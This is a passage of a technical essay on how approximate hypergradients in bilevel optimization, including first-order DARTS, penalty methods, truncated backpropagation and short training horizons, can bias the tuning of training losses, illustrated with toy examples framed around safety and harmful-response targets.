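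$$\nabla_\lambda F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\lambda F-\alpha\,\nabla^2_{\lambda w}\,g\;\nabla_wF .$$

The first-order version keeps only the direct term, which treats the network's weights as fixed when the architecture changes. The version that DARTS papers call second-order accounts for one training step, which replaces the inverse Hessian with the learning rate α.

DARTS became known for a failure in which skip connections fill the architecture after a long search and accuracy drops. *DARTS+* (2019) named this "collapse". *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) reproduced it in 12 settings, combining four sets of candidate operations with three image datasets. One set included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose it for five of eight connections. Validation error fell throughout the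 search, while the test error of the retrained networks rose.

They blamed sharp curvature. At a sharp minimum, rounding the mixture to a single operation per connection can raise the loss a lot. In one setting, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to λ had a correlation of 0.867 with test error across 24 architectures. Average test error fell in all 12 settings when they stopped the search once the smoothed eigenvalue had grown by more than a third in five epochs.

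Stronger regularization of the inner training also helped. On the candidate set with the noise operation, it made F worse, with the search network's validation accuracy falling from about 86% to 75%, but the retrained networks' test accuracy rose from 93% to 96%.

It is tempting to blame the deleted second derivatives, but every experiment in that paper used the version that keeps the mixed derivative. Zela and colleagues also argue that the optimization itself worked, since validation error kept falling. I'd be wary of that argument, 

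because validation error would fall anyway as the network's weights train.

Later work questioned the curvature diagnosis. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports searches with seven random seeds that showed no obvious collapse, and concludes that the eigenvalue test seems to reject good models along with bad ones. *DARTS-* (2020) makes the same criticism and attributes the collapse to skip connections, which have an unfair advantage because they carry gradients more easily than the other candidate operations. Adding a separate skip connection to carry gradients made collapse rare. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) replaced the validation loss with a different outer objective, and both the rising eigenvalues and the excess skip connections disappeared. These results don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that a better hypergradient alone would not have prevented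 the collapse.

### Rewriting the problem with a penalty

The rewriting approach starts by letting w vary freely and adding a constraint that w must be fully trained. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, state it as

$$\min_{w,\lambda} F(w,\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(w,\lambda)-\min_z g(z,\lambda)\le 0 .$$

The left side is the gap between the training loss at w and the lowest possible training loss. It can't be negative, so the constraint forces it to zero.

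Differentiating the lowest possible loss with respect to λ doesn't require second derivatives, even though that loss depends on λ through the trained weights w\*. The training loss is flat at w\*, so a small shift in w\* doesn't change it to first order. The derivative of the lowest loss is therefore ∇_λ g(w\*, λ), an ordinary gradient.

Next, a penalty with weight γ replaces the constraint:

$$L_\gamma(\lambda)=\min_w\Bigl\{F(w,\lambda)+\gamma\bigl[g(w,\lambda)-\min_z g(z,\lambda)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

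If w_γ is the minimizing w, the same flatness argument gives

$$\nabla L_\gamma=\nabla_\lambda F(w_\gamma,\lambda)+\gamma\bigl[\nabla_\lambda g(w_\gamma,\lambda)-\nabla_\lambda g(w^*,\lambda)\bigr].$$

In practice, this means training two copies of the model. For label smoothing, one copy trains on the smoothed loss and the other on the smoothed loss plus 1/γ times the calibration loss. If increasing the smoothing strength λ would raise the training loss less for the better-calibrated copy than for the other, the hypergradient is negative and λ goes up.

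The difference between the copies replaces the indirect term of the exact formula. For large γ, w_γ is approximately w\* − (1/γ)(∇²_ww g)⁻¹∇_wF, so γ times the bracket is close to that term. *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2025) interprets this as a finite difference and reduces its error with a symmetric version of the penalty.

BOME updates w and λ together, and at each step it sets γ to the smallest weight that makes the gap shrink at a chosen rate. By default it estimates the lowest training loss with ten gradient steps. Under assumptions weaker than strong convexity, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of these gradient steps, but more outer steps do not remove it. On toy problems with known answers, BOME reached the optimum, while three earlier methods missed it even after a search over their settings.

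### What a large penalty costs

In the two-weight problem, penalized descent settles at

$$\lambda=0.6+\frac{0.4}{5\gamma+6}.$$

The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/γ, but γ also multiplies any error in the difference between the copies. Suppose training always leaves one weight in one copy off by 0.001:

| γ | Error in λ from the penalty | Error in λ from imperfect training |
|---|---|---|
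| 10 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.00008 | 0.2 |

A larger γ helps only if training is accurate enough to support it. Doubling γ is a useful check, because if the penalty is the main source of error, λ will move by about as much as the bias that remains.

Flat directions need a larger γ to be weighted correctly. In problems of this kind, a direction with curvature h gets γh/(1 + γh) of its proper weight, so at γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets only 9%. A truncated Neumann series causes the same distortion, though here a larger γ reduces it.

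The penalized copy's value of F is also misleadingly low, because the copy trained partly on F. With γ = 10 in the two-weight problem, its F is 0.080, although no λ can bring a normally trained model below 0.100. Anyone reporting a safety score from such a run should measure it on the copy that trained on g alone.

For strongly convex training losses, *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient error is of order κ³/γ, where κ measures how badly conditioned the problem is. The penalized objective doesn't get rougher as γ grows, so the outer steps need not shrink for that reason. However, the variance from small batches can grow as γ². The method is guaranteed to reach a hypergradient of size ε with a number of samples proportional to ε⁻⁶, so ten times the precision could take a million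 times the data.

*On the Complexity of First-Order Methods in Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) points out that using the same batch for both copies cancels much of the noise. This requires each batch's gradient to change smoothly with the weights, and it improves the rate to ε⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues also pull the two copies back together whenever they drift further apart than theory allows. They still had to tune γ between 10 and 10,000 in their tests, which used only logistic regression models.

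Another option is to let γ grow during the run. Jia and Chen (2026), in *Fully First-Order Algorithms for Online Non-Convex Bilevel Optimization*, do this for data that change over time, multiplying γ by (1 + 1/t)^τ after step t. A small γ keeps the early steps stable, and a larger one reduces the bias later. In one experiment, they tuned each class's scale and offset in the training loss, using handwritten digits with very uneven class sizes. With τ = 1, γ rose from 5 to 2,000 over 400 steps. A variant that trains both copies to a fixed tolerance had the best class-balanced test accuracy of the methods compared. Their theory assumes a strongly convex training loss, so it doesn't cover the small convolutional network used in this experiment.

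### Where each shortcut is safe

| Shortcut | Reasonable when | Risky when |
|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | There is one task, or training takes a few small steps | Tasks differ in curvature and training is long |
| First-order DARTS | λ affects F mostly directly | λ affects F mostly through the trained weights |
| Deletion with λ only in the training loss | Never | Always: the hypergradient is zero, or comes only from a penalty on λ |
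| Randomized correction | Training is short and the first-order error is modest | λ appears only in the training loss |
| Fixed penalty | Both copies train almost to their minima, and doubling γ barely moves λ | Training is short or noisy, or the loss has very flat directions |
| Growing penalty | Training gets more accurate as γ rises | The amount of training and the batch size stay fixed while γ rises |

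## Differentiating through only the last training steps

Deleting the second derivatives leaves no hypergradient at all when λ appears only in the training loss. Truncated backpropagation is a compromise: train the model for T steps as usual, but carry derivatives back through only the last K of them. The estimate keeps the end of the sum in the full formula:

$$G_K=\nabla_\lambda F(w_T,\lambda)-\alpha\sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T}\nabla^2_{\lambda w}\,g(w_{t-1},\lambda)\,u_t .$$

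α and u_t are defined as before. K = 0 leaves only the direct term, and K = T gives the exact derivative of the run, provided the starting weights don't depend on λ. The backward pass needs only the last K sets of weights, so in the earlier example with a billion weights, K = 10 cuts the storage from 40 terabytes to 40 gigabytes.

The price is that the estimate treats the weights K steps before the end as if λ had never influenced them.

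### How fast the error shrinks

Training gradually forgets its past. If someone nudges the weights partway through, later steps pull them back toward the minimum, and on a strongly convex loss each step shrinks the nudge by a factor of at most 1 − αμ, where μ is the lowest curvature. The influence of λ on early steps fades in the same way. Shaban and colleagues turn this into a bound for small enough step sizes:

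$$\left\|G_K-\frac{dF}{d\lambda}\right\|\;\le\;(1-\alpha\mu)^K\;\frac{M}{\mu}\;\|\nabla_wF\| ,$$

where M is the largest size of the mixed derivative over the omitted steps. (They write γ for the step size and α for the curvature, so their factor is (1 − γα)^K.)

So the error shrinks exponentially in K, but the rate depends on the flattest direction. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes another 22 steps if αμ = 0.1, but 2,300 if αμ = 0.001.

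The bound also gets much worse if the loss is strongly convex only near the end of training, as one might hope for a neural network, because it then contains a factor that doubles with every omitted step. With T = 100 and K = 10, that factor is 2⁹¹. The actual error may still be small, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that.

If the error in the hypergradient is at most ε, the upper bound on the average squared norm of the true hypergradient shrinks with more outer updates to λ, but only until it is of order ε.

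### When the bias disappears

A wrong hypergradient can still be zero where the true one is zero. Shaban and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, descent with any K, even K = 1, converges to an exact stationary point of the intended objective. Some conditions are fairly routine: strong convexity near the final weights, continuous second derivatives, long enough training with small enough steps, and no sampling noise in the outer objective. The other two are much more restrictive.

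The first is that the mixed derivative must have full column rank. With K = 1, the indirect term of the estimate is the mixed derivative multiplied by ∇_wF. If the mixed derivative has full column rank, this product is zero only when ∇_wF is zero, and then the true indirect term is zero too. But full column rank requires at least as many tuned parameters as model weights. Tuning a single smoothing level for a network with millions of weights falls far short of this, and so does tuning one weight per fine-tuning example for a large language model.

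The second is that the direct term must not conflict strongly with the indirect one. If D is the direct term, I the true indirect term and I_K its truncated version, the condition is

$$D^{\top}(D+I+I_K)\;\ge\;c\,\|D\|^2$$

for some positive c. It holds automatically if λ appears only in the training loss, because then D = 0.

Shaban and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two weights and two tuned parameters. With K = 1, λ converged to an exact stationary point. They then added 5‖λ − (1, 0)‖² to F, which creates a direct term, and λ settled at a worse point with K = 1. The bias fell quickly as K increased.

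### Example A: a penalty on λ

The smallest case has one weight and one tuned parameter:

$$g=\tfrac12 h(w-\lambda)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+0.05\,\lambda^2,\qquad \alpha h=0.1 .$$

The first term of F represents the safety target, and the second penalizes moving the training loss away from its standard form. Full training gives w = λ, so the best λ is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

Each training step closes a tenth of the gap between w and λ. If λ changes by one unit for only the last K steps, w moves by 1 − 0.9^K instead of by 1. The truncated hypergradient is therefore

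$$(1-0.9^K)(\lambda-1)+0.1\,\lambda .$$

| K | Multiplier on the safety term | λ where descent stops | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.867 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.045 |

Truncation multiplies the safety term by 1 − 0.9^K and leaves the penalty unchanged. With K = 1, the run finds the same λ as it would without truncation under a penalty of 0.5λ², ten times the intended one. The safety term is then about 30 times as large as at the true optimum.

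Shaban and colleagues prove that the bias can be permanent, using a problem of the same form. The condition on the direct term fails because, near the optimum, the penalty pulls λ down while the safety term pulls it up. Without the penalty, K = 1 would still reach the right answer, λ = 1, but more slowly. So if the penalty is only meant to keep λ in a sensible range, a hard limit on λ is safer in this example. Shrinking the safety term then doesn't change which way λ moves, so λ stops either at the limit or at the true optimum.

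### Example B: a flat direction

In the second example λ appears only in the training loss, so the direct term can't cause trouble. Training pulls two weights toward the same λ, one of them much more weakly:

$$g=\tfrac12(w_1-\lambda)^2+\tfrac12(0.01)(w_2-\lambda)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12w_1^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2,\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

A curvature of 0.01 can arise when only 1% of the training examples involve w₂. For example, w₂ might control how the model handles a rare kind of dangerous request. F depends equally on both weights, and the best compromise is λ = 0.5, which gives F = 0.250.

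| K | λ where descent stops | F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.421 |
| 1,000 | 0.387 | 0.263 |
| Exact | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Starting from λ = 0, the K = 10 run lowers F from 0.500 to 0.485 and stops. The true hypergradient at that point is −0.97, almost the same as the −1 at the start, so raising λ further would still lower F. A plot of F would show a small improvement followed by a plateau, which could wrongly suggest that there was little to gain.

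In ten steps, changing λ moves w₁ by 65% of its eventual response but w₂ by only 1%, so the run minimizes an objective in which w₂ counts about 1/65 as much as w₁. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because there are two weights and only one λ. Their contributions to the estimate can cancel without either being zero, and truncation changes where they cancel. If each weight had its own tuned parameter, even K = 1 would find the right values, 0 and 1, although the second would move 100 times more slowly at first.

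The same thing can happen when the outer objective combines harm with a penalty on refusing harmless requests. If harmful behavior depends on flat directions and refusals depend on steep ones, truncation has the same effect as raising the weight on the refusal penalty above the value the designer chose.

Doubling K is not a reliable check on this. Going from K = 10 to K = 20 moves λ only from 0.015 to 0.022, so λ appears to have nearly converged when it is still 0.478 away from the optimum. Getting within 0.01 takes about 3,200 steps. The warning sign is that λ grew by almost half, even though the absolute change was small. Comparing the computed hypergradient with a finite difference, which measures how F changes after full training at two nearby values of λ, would expose the bias directly.

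### How truncation performed in experiments

Shaban and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than example B. In their data-cleaning task, they trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels. They tuned one weight per image to lower the classifier's loss on a clean validation set, using 1,000 outer updates with 100 training steps each.

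| K | Validation loss | Test accuracy | F1 score for finding bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | 87.50% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.383 | 88.05% | 0.89 |
| 25 | 0.382 | 88.12% | 0.89 |
| 100 (exact) | 0.380 | 88.33% | 0.88 |

K = 5 captured about nine tenths of the difference in validation loss between K = 1 and the exact gradient, and ran about twice as fast as the exact gradient. However, the true hypergradient did not go to zero in the truncated runs, and its final size fell only slowly as K increased. The problem meets every condition of the convergence theorem except full column rank, which fails because the classifier has 7,850 weights and there are only 5,000 tuned parameters. So this looks like the bias in example B, but with much milder consequences.

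Their second task was to learn several image classifiers at once while tuning how strongly each pair should resemble each other. With K = 1, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true hypergradient was sometimes negative. At those points, a small enough step along the estimate makes F worse. This did not show up in test accuracy. On the harder of the two image datasets, accuracy was 34.4% with K = 1 and 34.7% with the exact gradient, with overlapping error margins of about 0.6 points.

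Truncation also reached higher accuracy than the exact gradient for a similar amount of computation. The task was to recognize handwritten characters from one example each, with 50 training steps per outer update. After 5,000 outer updates, differentiating through only the last 10 steps (K = 10) gave 96.3% accuracy and the exact gradient gave 95.8%. In slightly less time than the exact run had taken, K = 10 could complete 15,000 updates and reach 97.8%. The error in the truncated hypergradient shrank exponentially with K only when the inner loss included a penalty that kept the weights near a learned center.

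They conclude that exact convergence seems uncommon in practice, but that truncation gives similar results with less time and memory. That seems fair for average accuracy, but it is unclear how far it carries over to safety targets. Every score in these experiments is an average over ordinary examples, and steep directions probably account for most of it. Truncation could be much worse for a target that depends on rare examples, and the average scores would not show it.

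### Updating λ after every training step

The cheapest version of truncation uses K = 1 and doesn't wait for training to finish. Luketina, Berglund and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters*, called it T1–T2, after the two datasets it alternates between. Each weight update uses the training set T1. Each update of λ uses the validation set T2 and asks only how λ affected the latest weight update:

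$$G_1=-\alpha\,\nabla^2_{\lambda w}\,g\;\nabla_wF .$$

As in second-order DARTS, α replaces the inverse Hessian. The method therefore stops updating λ when the validation gradient is orthogonal to the change each tuned parameter makes in the training gradient. Luketina and colleagues call the method "greedy" and say they can't guarantee convergence.

They also point out that giving each weight its own learning rate could move the stopping point. In Example B, with one step size for both weights, K = 1 settles at λ = 0.0099. If w₂ instead gets a step size of 10, each weight closes a tenth of its gap per step, and K = 1 settles at exactly 0.5. Changing the optimizer has therefore changed the objective, in this case for the better, because the larger step for w₂ cancels its lower curvature. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also gives each weight its own step size, but it bases them on the size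 of recent gradients, so they aren't guaranteed to match the curvature.

Luketina and colleagues hoped for a similar benefit from batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and makes the Hessian closer to the identity matrix. In tests on three image datasets, T1–T2 moved the strengths of noise and weight penalties into the good regions that a grid search had found. Updating λ after every tenth training step added only about 30% to the computation needed for training. Models retrained with the final values did well when the original runs had done well. The researchers did not tune the learning rate, because they suspected that information from one step was not enough.

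One-step updates are still common. *Meta-Calibration* uses one for label smoothing, and *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists several current methods that use them to weight language-model training data. Many of these methods also simulate only one step of training before they measure F, which is a separate source of bias.

### The truncated Neumann series as damping

Implicit differentiation has the same weakness when the Neumann series stops early. The match between K terms of the series and K steps of backpropagation is exact for a quadratic training loss, even before training has finished. Vicol and colleagues describe the effect as damping:

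$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j\;\approx\;\Bigl(H+\frac{1}{\alpha K}I\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where H is the Hessian. Stopping the series early is roughly like adding 1/(αK) to every curvature before inverting. Steep directions barely notice the addition. In directions with curvature far below 1/(αK), the addition dominates, and the response to λ nearly vanishes.

The damped inverse also describes a slightly different training problem. It gives the weights' response to λ when a quadratic penalty with curvature 1/(αK) holds them near their current values. The penalty has little effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, but where the loss is nearly flat, it keeps the weights close to their current values.

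In example B, with α = 0.1 and K = 10, the added curvature is 1. That is 100 times the curvature in w₂'s direction, so w₂ gets about 1% of its proper influence. In general, a direction with curvature h gets about

$$\frac{\alpha K h}{1+\alpha K h}$$

of its proper influence. This is the expression for the penalty method with αK in place of the penalty weight γ. By this measure, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 distort the objective about as much as a penalty weight of 100.

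This gives a rough way to choose K before a run. If the safety target depends on directions with curvature h, αK should be well above 1/h. At αK = 10/h, the damping formula gives those directions about 91% of their proper influence. However, people rarely know the curvature of the directions that matter. The required K can also be very large. With a learning rate of α = 0.001 and h = 0.01, setting αK = 10/h requires a million steps.

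Conjugate gradient, another iterative method for solving the linear system, gets more out of each step. Shaban and colleagues compare the error bounds at the best allowed step size. If κ is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, the error after K steps is of order

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1\kappa\Bigr)^K\ \text{for truncation},\qquad \Bigl(1-\frac1{\sqrt\kappa}\Bigr)^K\ \text{for conjugate gradient}.$$

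For κ = 100, as in example B, cutting the error bound tenfold takes about 230 steps in the first case and 22 in the second. They would still prefer truncated backpropagation in most practical cases because, unlike the implicit formula, it doesn't assume fully trained weights. It can also tune settings of the training process itself, such as the learning rate, which don't appear in the implicit formula.

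### When leaving out early steps helps

Truncation doesn't always reduce accuracy. Full backpropagation gives the exact derivative for the actual training run, but the designer may want the derivative for a fully trained model. In that case, early steps contribute second derivatives evaluated at weights far from their final values. With weight decay, for example, the mixed derivative equals the current weights, which are random at the start of training.

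Mehmood and colleagues separate the two effects. Suppose the first S steps run without derivatives and the next K steps with them. If every training step shrinks distances between weights by a factor of at least ρ < 1, the error in the derivative of the weights is at most

$$\rho^K D_0+K\rho^{K+S-1}\,\Gamma E_0 .$$

D₀ is the initial error in the derivative, E₀ is the initial distance of the weights from the minimum, and Γ measures how fast the second derivatives change as the weights move. The first term is the usual truncation error, and only a larger K reduces it. The second term comes from evaluating derivatives at weights that have not converged. It can grow with K at first, which explains why longer unrolling sometimes makes the estimate worse. Training for extra steps without differentiating through them reduces this second term.

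Those extra steps take relatively little compute, because carrying the derivative back through a step takes three to four times as much compute as the step itself. Mehmood and colleagues give the example of a run with 500 training steps and derivatives through all of them. At a ratio of three, the same compute is enough for 800 training steps with derivatives through the last 400.

In examples A and B the second derivatives are constant, so Γ is zero and truncation can only hurt. For real networks, the best split depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, and the bound assumes that training contracts everywhere. Mehmood and colleagues therefore suggest choosing K by rules of thumb. Training longer and differentiating through only the last steps is a sensible default, but there must be enough of those steps for the flat directions to respond.

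### Using the implicit formula too early

People often apply the implicit formula before training has reached a minimum. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting bias by a constant times the distance from the current weights to the minimum. The constant grows like 1/μ² as the lowest curvature μ falls, so if μ is ten times smaller, the bias can be a hundred times larger at the same distance.

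The distance to the minimum is also harder to control on a flat loss. If training stops once the gradient has size δ, strong convexity guarantees only that the weights are within δ/μ of the minimum, so the bound on the bias is of order δ/μ³. On a flat loss, a small training gradient is therefore weak evidence that the hypergradient is accurate.

This error is separate from the truncation error, for which Wu and colleagues give a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of Neumann terms. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) adds a third error, in the mixed derivative. These errors are not independent. In the analysis of *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2026), the error in solving the linear system depends partly on how precisely the inner problem was solved. If the weights are badly trained, adding Neumann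 terms mostly produces a more precise solution to the wrong linear system.

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *IGT-OMD*, give a simple case in which the error never averages out. In the notation used here, their problem is

$$g=\tfrac12\mu(w-b\lambda)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12(w-a\lambda)^2,\qquad c=b-a>0 .$$

Full training gives w = bλ, so the best λ is 0, with F = 0. Now suppose training always stops a little too high, at w = bλ + ε. The computed hypergradient is c²λ + cε, and descent settles at

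$$\lambda=-\frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

At this λ, a fully trained model has F = ε²/2. Changing the outer step size cannot remove this loss. The error in λ can also be much larger than the training error. For example, it is 0.1 when c = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

The outer loop doesn't detect any of this, because it measures F at the weights it has, where w − aλ = cλ + ε = 0. The measured outer loss is exactly zero, the best possible value, because the outer loop has tuned λ to cancel the error in training. The loss appears only when someone trains the model to completion.

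Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the final model will be trained. Shaban and colleagues define the trained model as whatever a fixed training routine returns, and they consider it an advantage that λ can compensate for an imperfect routine. This compensation is correct if the final model goes through the same routine and stops at the same point, but if the final run is longer, λ corrects for an error that is no longer there. A fixed training error in every round makes the displacement permanent, but Amoh and colleagues note that it disappears if each round continues from the previous weights and the error shrinks to zero over the run.

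## Choosing how much training to simulate

Truncation shortens only the backward pass, while a short horizon shortens training itself. The outer loop trains the model for T steps, measures F, and differentiates through all T steps. The hypergradient can be exact and still lead to the wrong λ, because it is computed on a barely trained model and the final model will train for much longer.

One weight is enough to show this. Suppose training starts from w = 0 at every outer update, with

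$$g=\tfrac12(w-\lambda)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12(w-1)^2,\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

Full training gives w = λ, so the best λ is 1. But T steps bring w only to (1 − 0.9^T)λ, so descent on the T-step score settles at λ = 1/(1 − 0.9^T).

| T | λ where descent stops | F after T steps | F after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 0 | 0.00001 |

The outer loop measures a perfect score in every row because λ compensates for the missing training, as in Amoh and colleagues' example. Truncation alone would do no harm here if the model were fully trained.

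### Why a greedy schedule cuts the learning rate early

The best-studied case is the learning rate. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analyzed it with a noisy quadratic model, in which each training batch gives a slightly different loss:

$$\hat g(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,(w_i-c_i)^2 .$$

The curvatures h_i stay fixed, but every batch draws new values of c_i, with mean 0 and variance σ_i². The true minimum is therefore at w = 0. If A_i is the average of w_i², one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate α changes it to

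$$(1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term is what remains of the old distance from the minimum, and the second is new noise from the batch. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster but adds more noise.

In a simple example, the loss has a steep direction with h = 1 and σ² = 1, and a flat direction with h = 0.01 and, for simplicity, no noise. Training has run at α = 0.5 until the steep direction settled. Noise in that direction now contributes 0.167 to the expected loss, and the flat direction, still far from its minimum, contributes 0.5. Another step at α = 0.5 lowers the total by 0.005. A step at α = 0.26 lowers it by 0.044, almost nine times as much, and nearly all of that comes from reduced noise in the steep direction.

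A greedy schedule, which picks the best learning rate for the next step only, therefore sets the rate to 0.26 and then keeps cutting it, down to about 0.02. At that rate, reducing the loss in the flat direction tenfold takes about 5,800 steps, compared with 230 at 0.5. It would be better to keep the rate high until the loss in the flat direction has fallen, and only then cut the rate to remove the noise.

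The effect occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, greedily choosing the learning rate and momentum (the fraction of each step carried into the next) is equivalent to conjugate gradient, which reaches the lowest loss possible for a gradient method at every step. If there is noise but every direction has the same curvature and noise level, a single number describes how far training has come. Lowering that number now always helps later, so the greedy learning rate is optimal for plain gradient descent.

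Wu and colleagues compared three schedules on a problem with 1,000 directions whose curvatures differed greatly. One schedule minimized the expected loss after 250 steps, another was greedy, and the third used the best fixed learning rate and momentum.

| Schedule | Final expected loss |
|---|---|
| Optimized for step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best fixed values | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

So adapting the learning rate greedily was worse than not adapting it. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, making progress in the flat directions but almost none in the steep ones. The loss dropped sharply once the schedule began to lower the rate.

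### The same bias in real networks

Their next test used a small network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). The learning rate followed

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

and the outer problem tuned α₀ and the decay exponent β for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best β for 100 steps was more than two orders of magnitude larger than the best β for 20,000 steps, which means a much faster decay. When they trained networks for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the 100-step schedule ended with a training loss more than three orders of magnitude higher. The differences in classification error were smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule had a noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

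A bad hypergradient can't explain this, because Wu and colleagues mapped F for each horizon with 2,500 random samples and took the best schedules from those maps.

They also warn that a weak outer optimizer can hide the problem. λ may get stuck at a value that works well before it reaches the short-horizon optimum, as it did in their early experiments. A better outer optimizer would then make the trained model worse. Grosse (2022) says in the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* that papers have reported false successes for this reason. Anyone who gets good results from a short horizon should therefore run the outer loop for longer, or with a larger step size, and check whether retrained models get worse.

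### What carries over to a safety loss

Grosse believes the bias affects any outer optimization that can change the learning rate, even indirectly. Tuning a loss can often do this. Under plain gradient descent, halving every example weight has the same effect as halving the learning rate, so tuning the weights over a short horizon could lower them all just because that reduces noise. Making the weights sum to a constant prevents this.

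The requirement for noise and uneven curvature applies to learning rates, but neither is necessary when λ changes the training loss itself. The one-weight example above has no noise and only one curvature, yet T = 10 still gives the wrong λ. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* reports the same kind of shift on a small noiseless benchmark, where one training step moved the apparent optimum away from the true one.

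A short horizon may favor penalties that act early. Suppose a designer can add one of two penalties when training a model that gives harmful responses to 10% of test requests. Penalty A eventually lowers the rate to 6%, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. Penalty B eventually lowers it to 2%, but closes a thousandth of the remaining gap at each step.

| Training steps | Harmful responses with A | Harmful responses with B |
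|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 6.0% | 2.1% |

With any horizon below about 690 steps, meta-optimization selects A, although B ends up with a third as many harmful responses. Real penalties could differ like this if, for example, one quickly raises the probability of common refusal phrases while another slowly changes how the model handles rare requests. Similarly, a penalty that lowers confidence from the first step could score better in a short simulation than one that prevents overconfidence late in training.

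This is an inference from how the bias works. No one seems to have published a test of it on a safety loss, and it is unknown how often safety penalties act at such different speeds.

### Cases where a short horizon worked

Lichtarge, Alberti and Kumar (2022), in *Simple and Effective Gradient-Based Tuning of Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the shortest possible horizon. After every training step, they updated the learning rate, the momentum, or both, according to the loss on one held-out batch.

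For translation models with 121 million weights, the outer loop lowered the learning rate as far as the outer step size allowed, as Wu and colleagues predict. Some of these runs still beat the baseline, but only when the outer step size was too small for the outer loop to converge, which is the situation Wu and colleagues warn about.

Momentum behaved differently. With a large enough outer step size, it followed roughly the same falling schedule from every starting value, and all of these runs beat the baseline. On German-to-English translation, tuning momentum scored 39.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 38.6 for the baseline and 39.4 or 39.5 for the best of 100 runs with fixed settings. Lichtarge and colleagues conclude that momentum has no short-horizon bias. Tuning it clearly did no harm, but the evidence falls a bit short of their conclusion, because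 the greedy schedule in the noisy quadratic model also cuts momentum early, and they didn't compare their schedule with one tuned for a long horizon.

Their other result is harder to explain. When they tuned only the learning rate while pretraining a small T5 language model, it fell too early, and no run beat the baseline. When they also tuned momentum, the learning rate rose at first and then fell gradually, and training converged three times as fast. So whether the bias affects a setting can depend on which other settings are tuned with it.

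Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (*DataRater*, 2025) tuned a model to rate how useful training text is. They differentiated through only two training steps at a time, using eight language models with 400 million weights each. They then used the finished ratings to filter datasets, and trained new models on them from scratch for 5,000 to 48,000 steps. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across model sizes, datasets and measures, and the new models matched those trained on unfiltered data with up to 46.6% less compute. Most of the exceptions were on the dataset that was already the cleanest.

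Calian and colleagues also tried windows of one, four and eight steps, and found that two steps worked about as well as four or eight. Even eight steps is a tiny fraction of 48,000, so the retrained models are much better evidence about slow effects than this comparison is.

Several features of the method probably helped. The eight models keep training between outer updates, with occasional restarts, so the two-step windows fall late in training as well as early. The example weights in each batch sum to 1, so the outer loop can't use them to lower the learning rate. The low-rated text also included garbled encodings and long tables of numbers, which are probably poor training data at every stage. The ranking after two steps may therefore match the ranking after 48,000, but penalties A and B show that such a match can't be assumed.

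Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe an even more ambitious system, DiscoRL, on the project page *disco rl*. Here λ is a neural network that defines the whole training loss for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. They trained this network on 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged to train new agents in other environments, where it matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with more weights and more training data than those used to discover it.

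The agents used for discovery trained for 20 to 200 million steps in their environments, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure. Differentiating through all of those steps would take a very large amount of computation. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) developed the memory-saving method that DiscoRL and DataRater both use. They note that computation grows linearly with the number of training steps in the window, so people often have to use short windows.

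These systems show that a loss or data filter tuned over short windows can remain useful over much longer training. But they were tuned for general performance, so the earlier caution about average scores and rare examples applies to them too.

### When a long simulation makes the gradient useless

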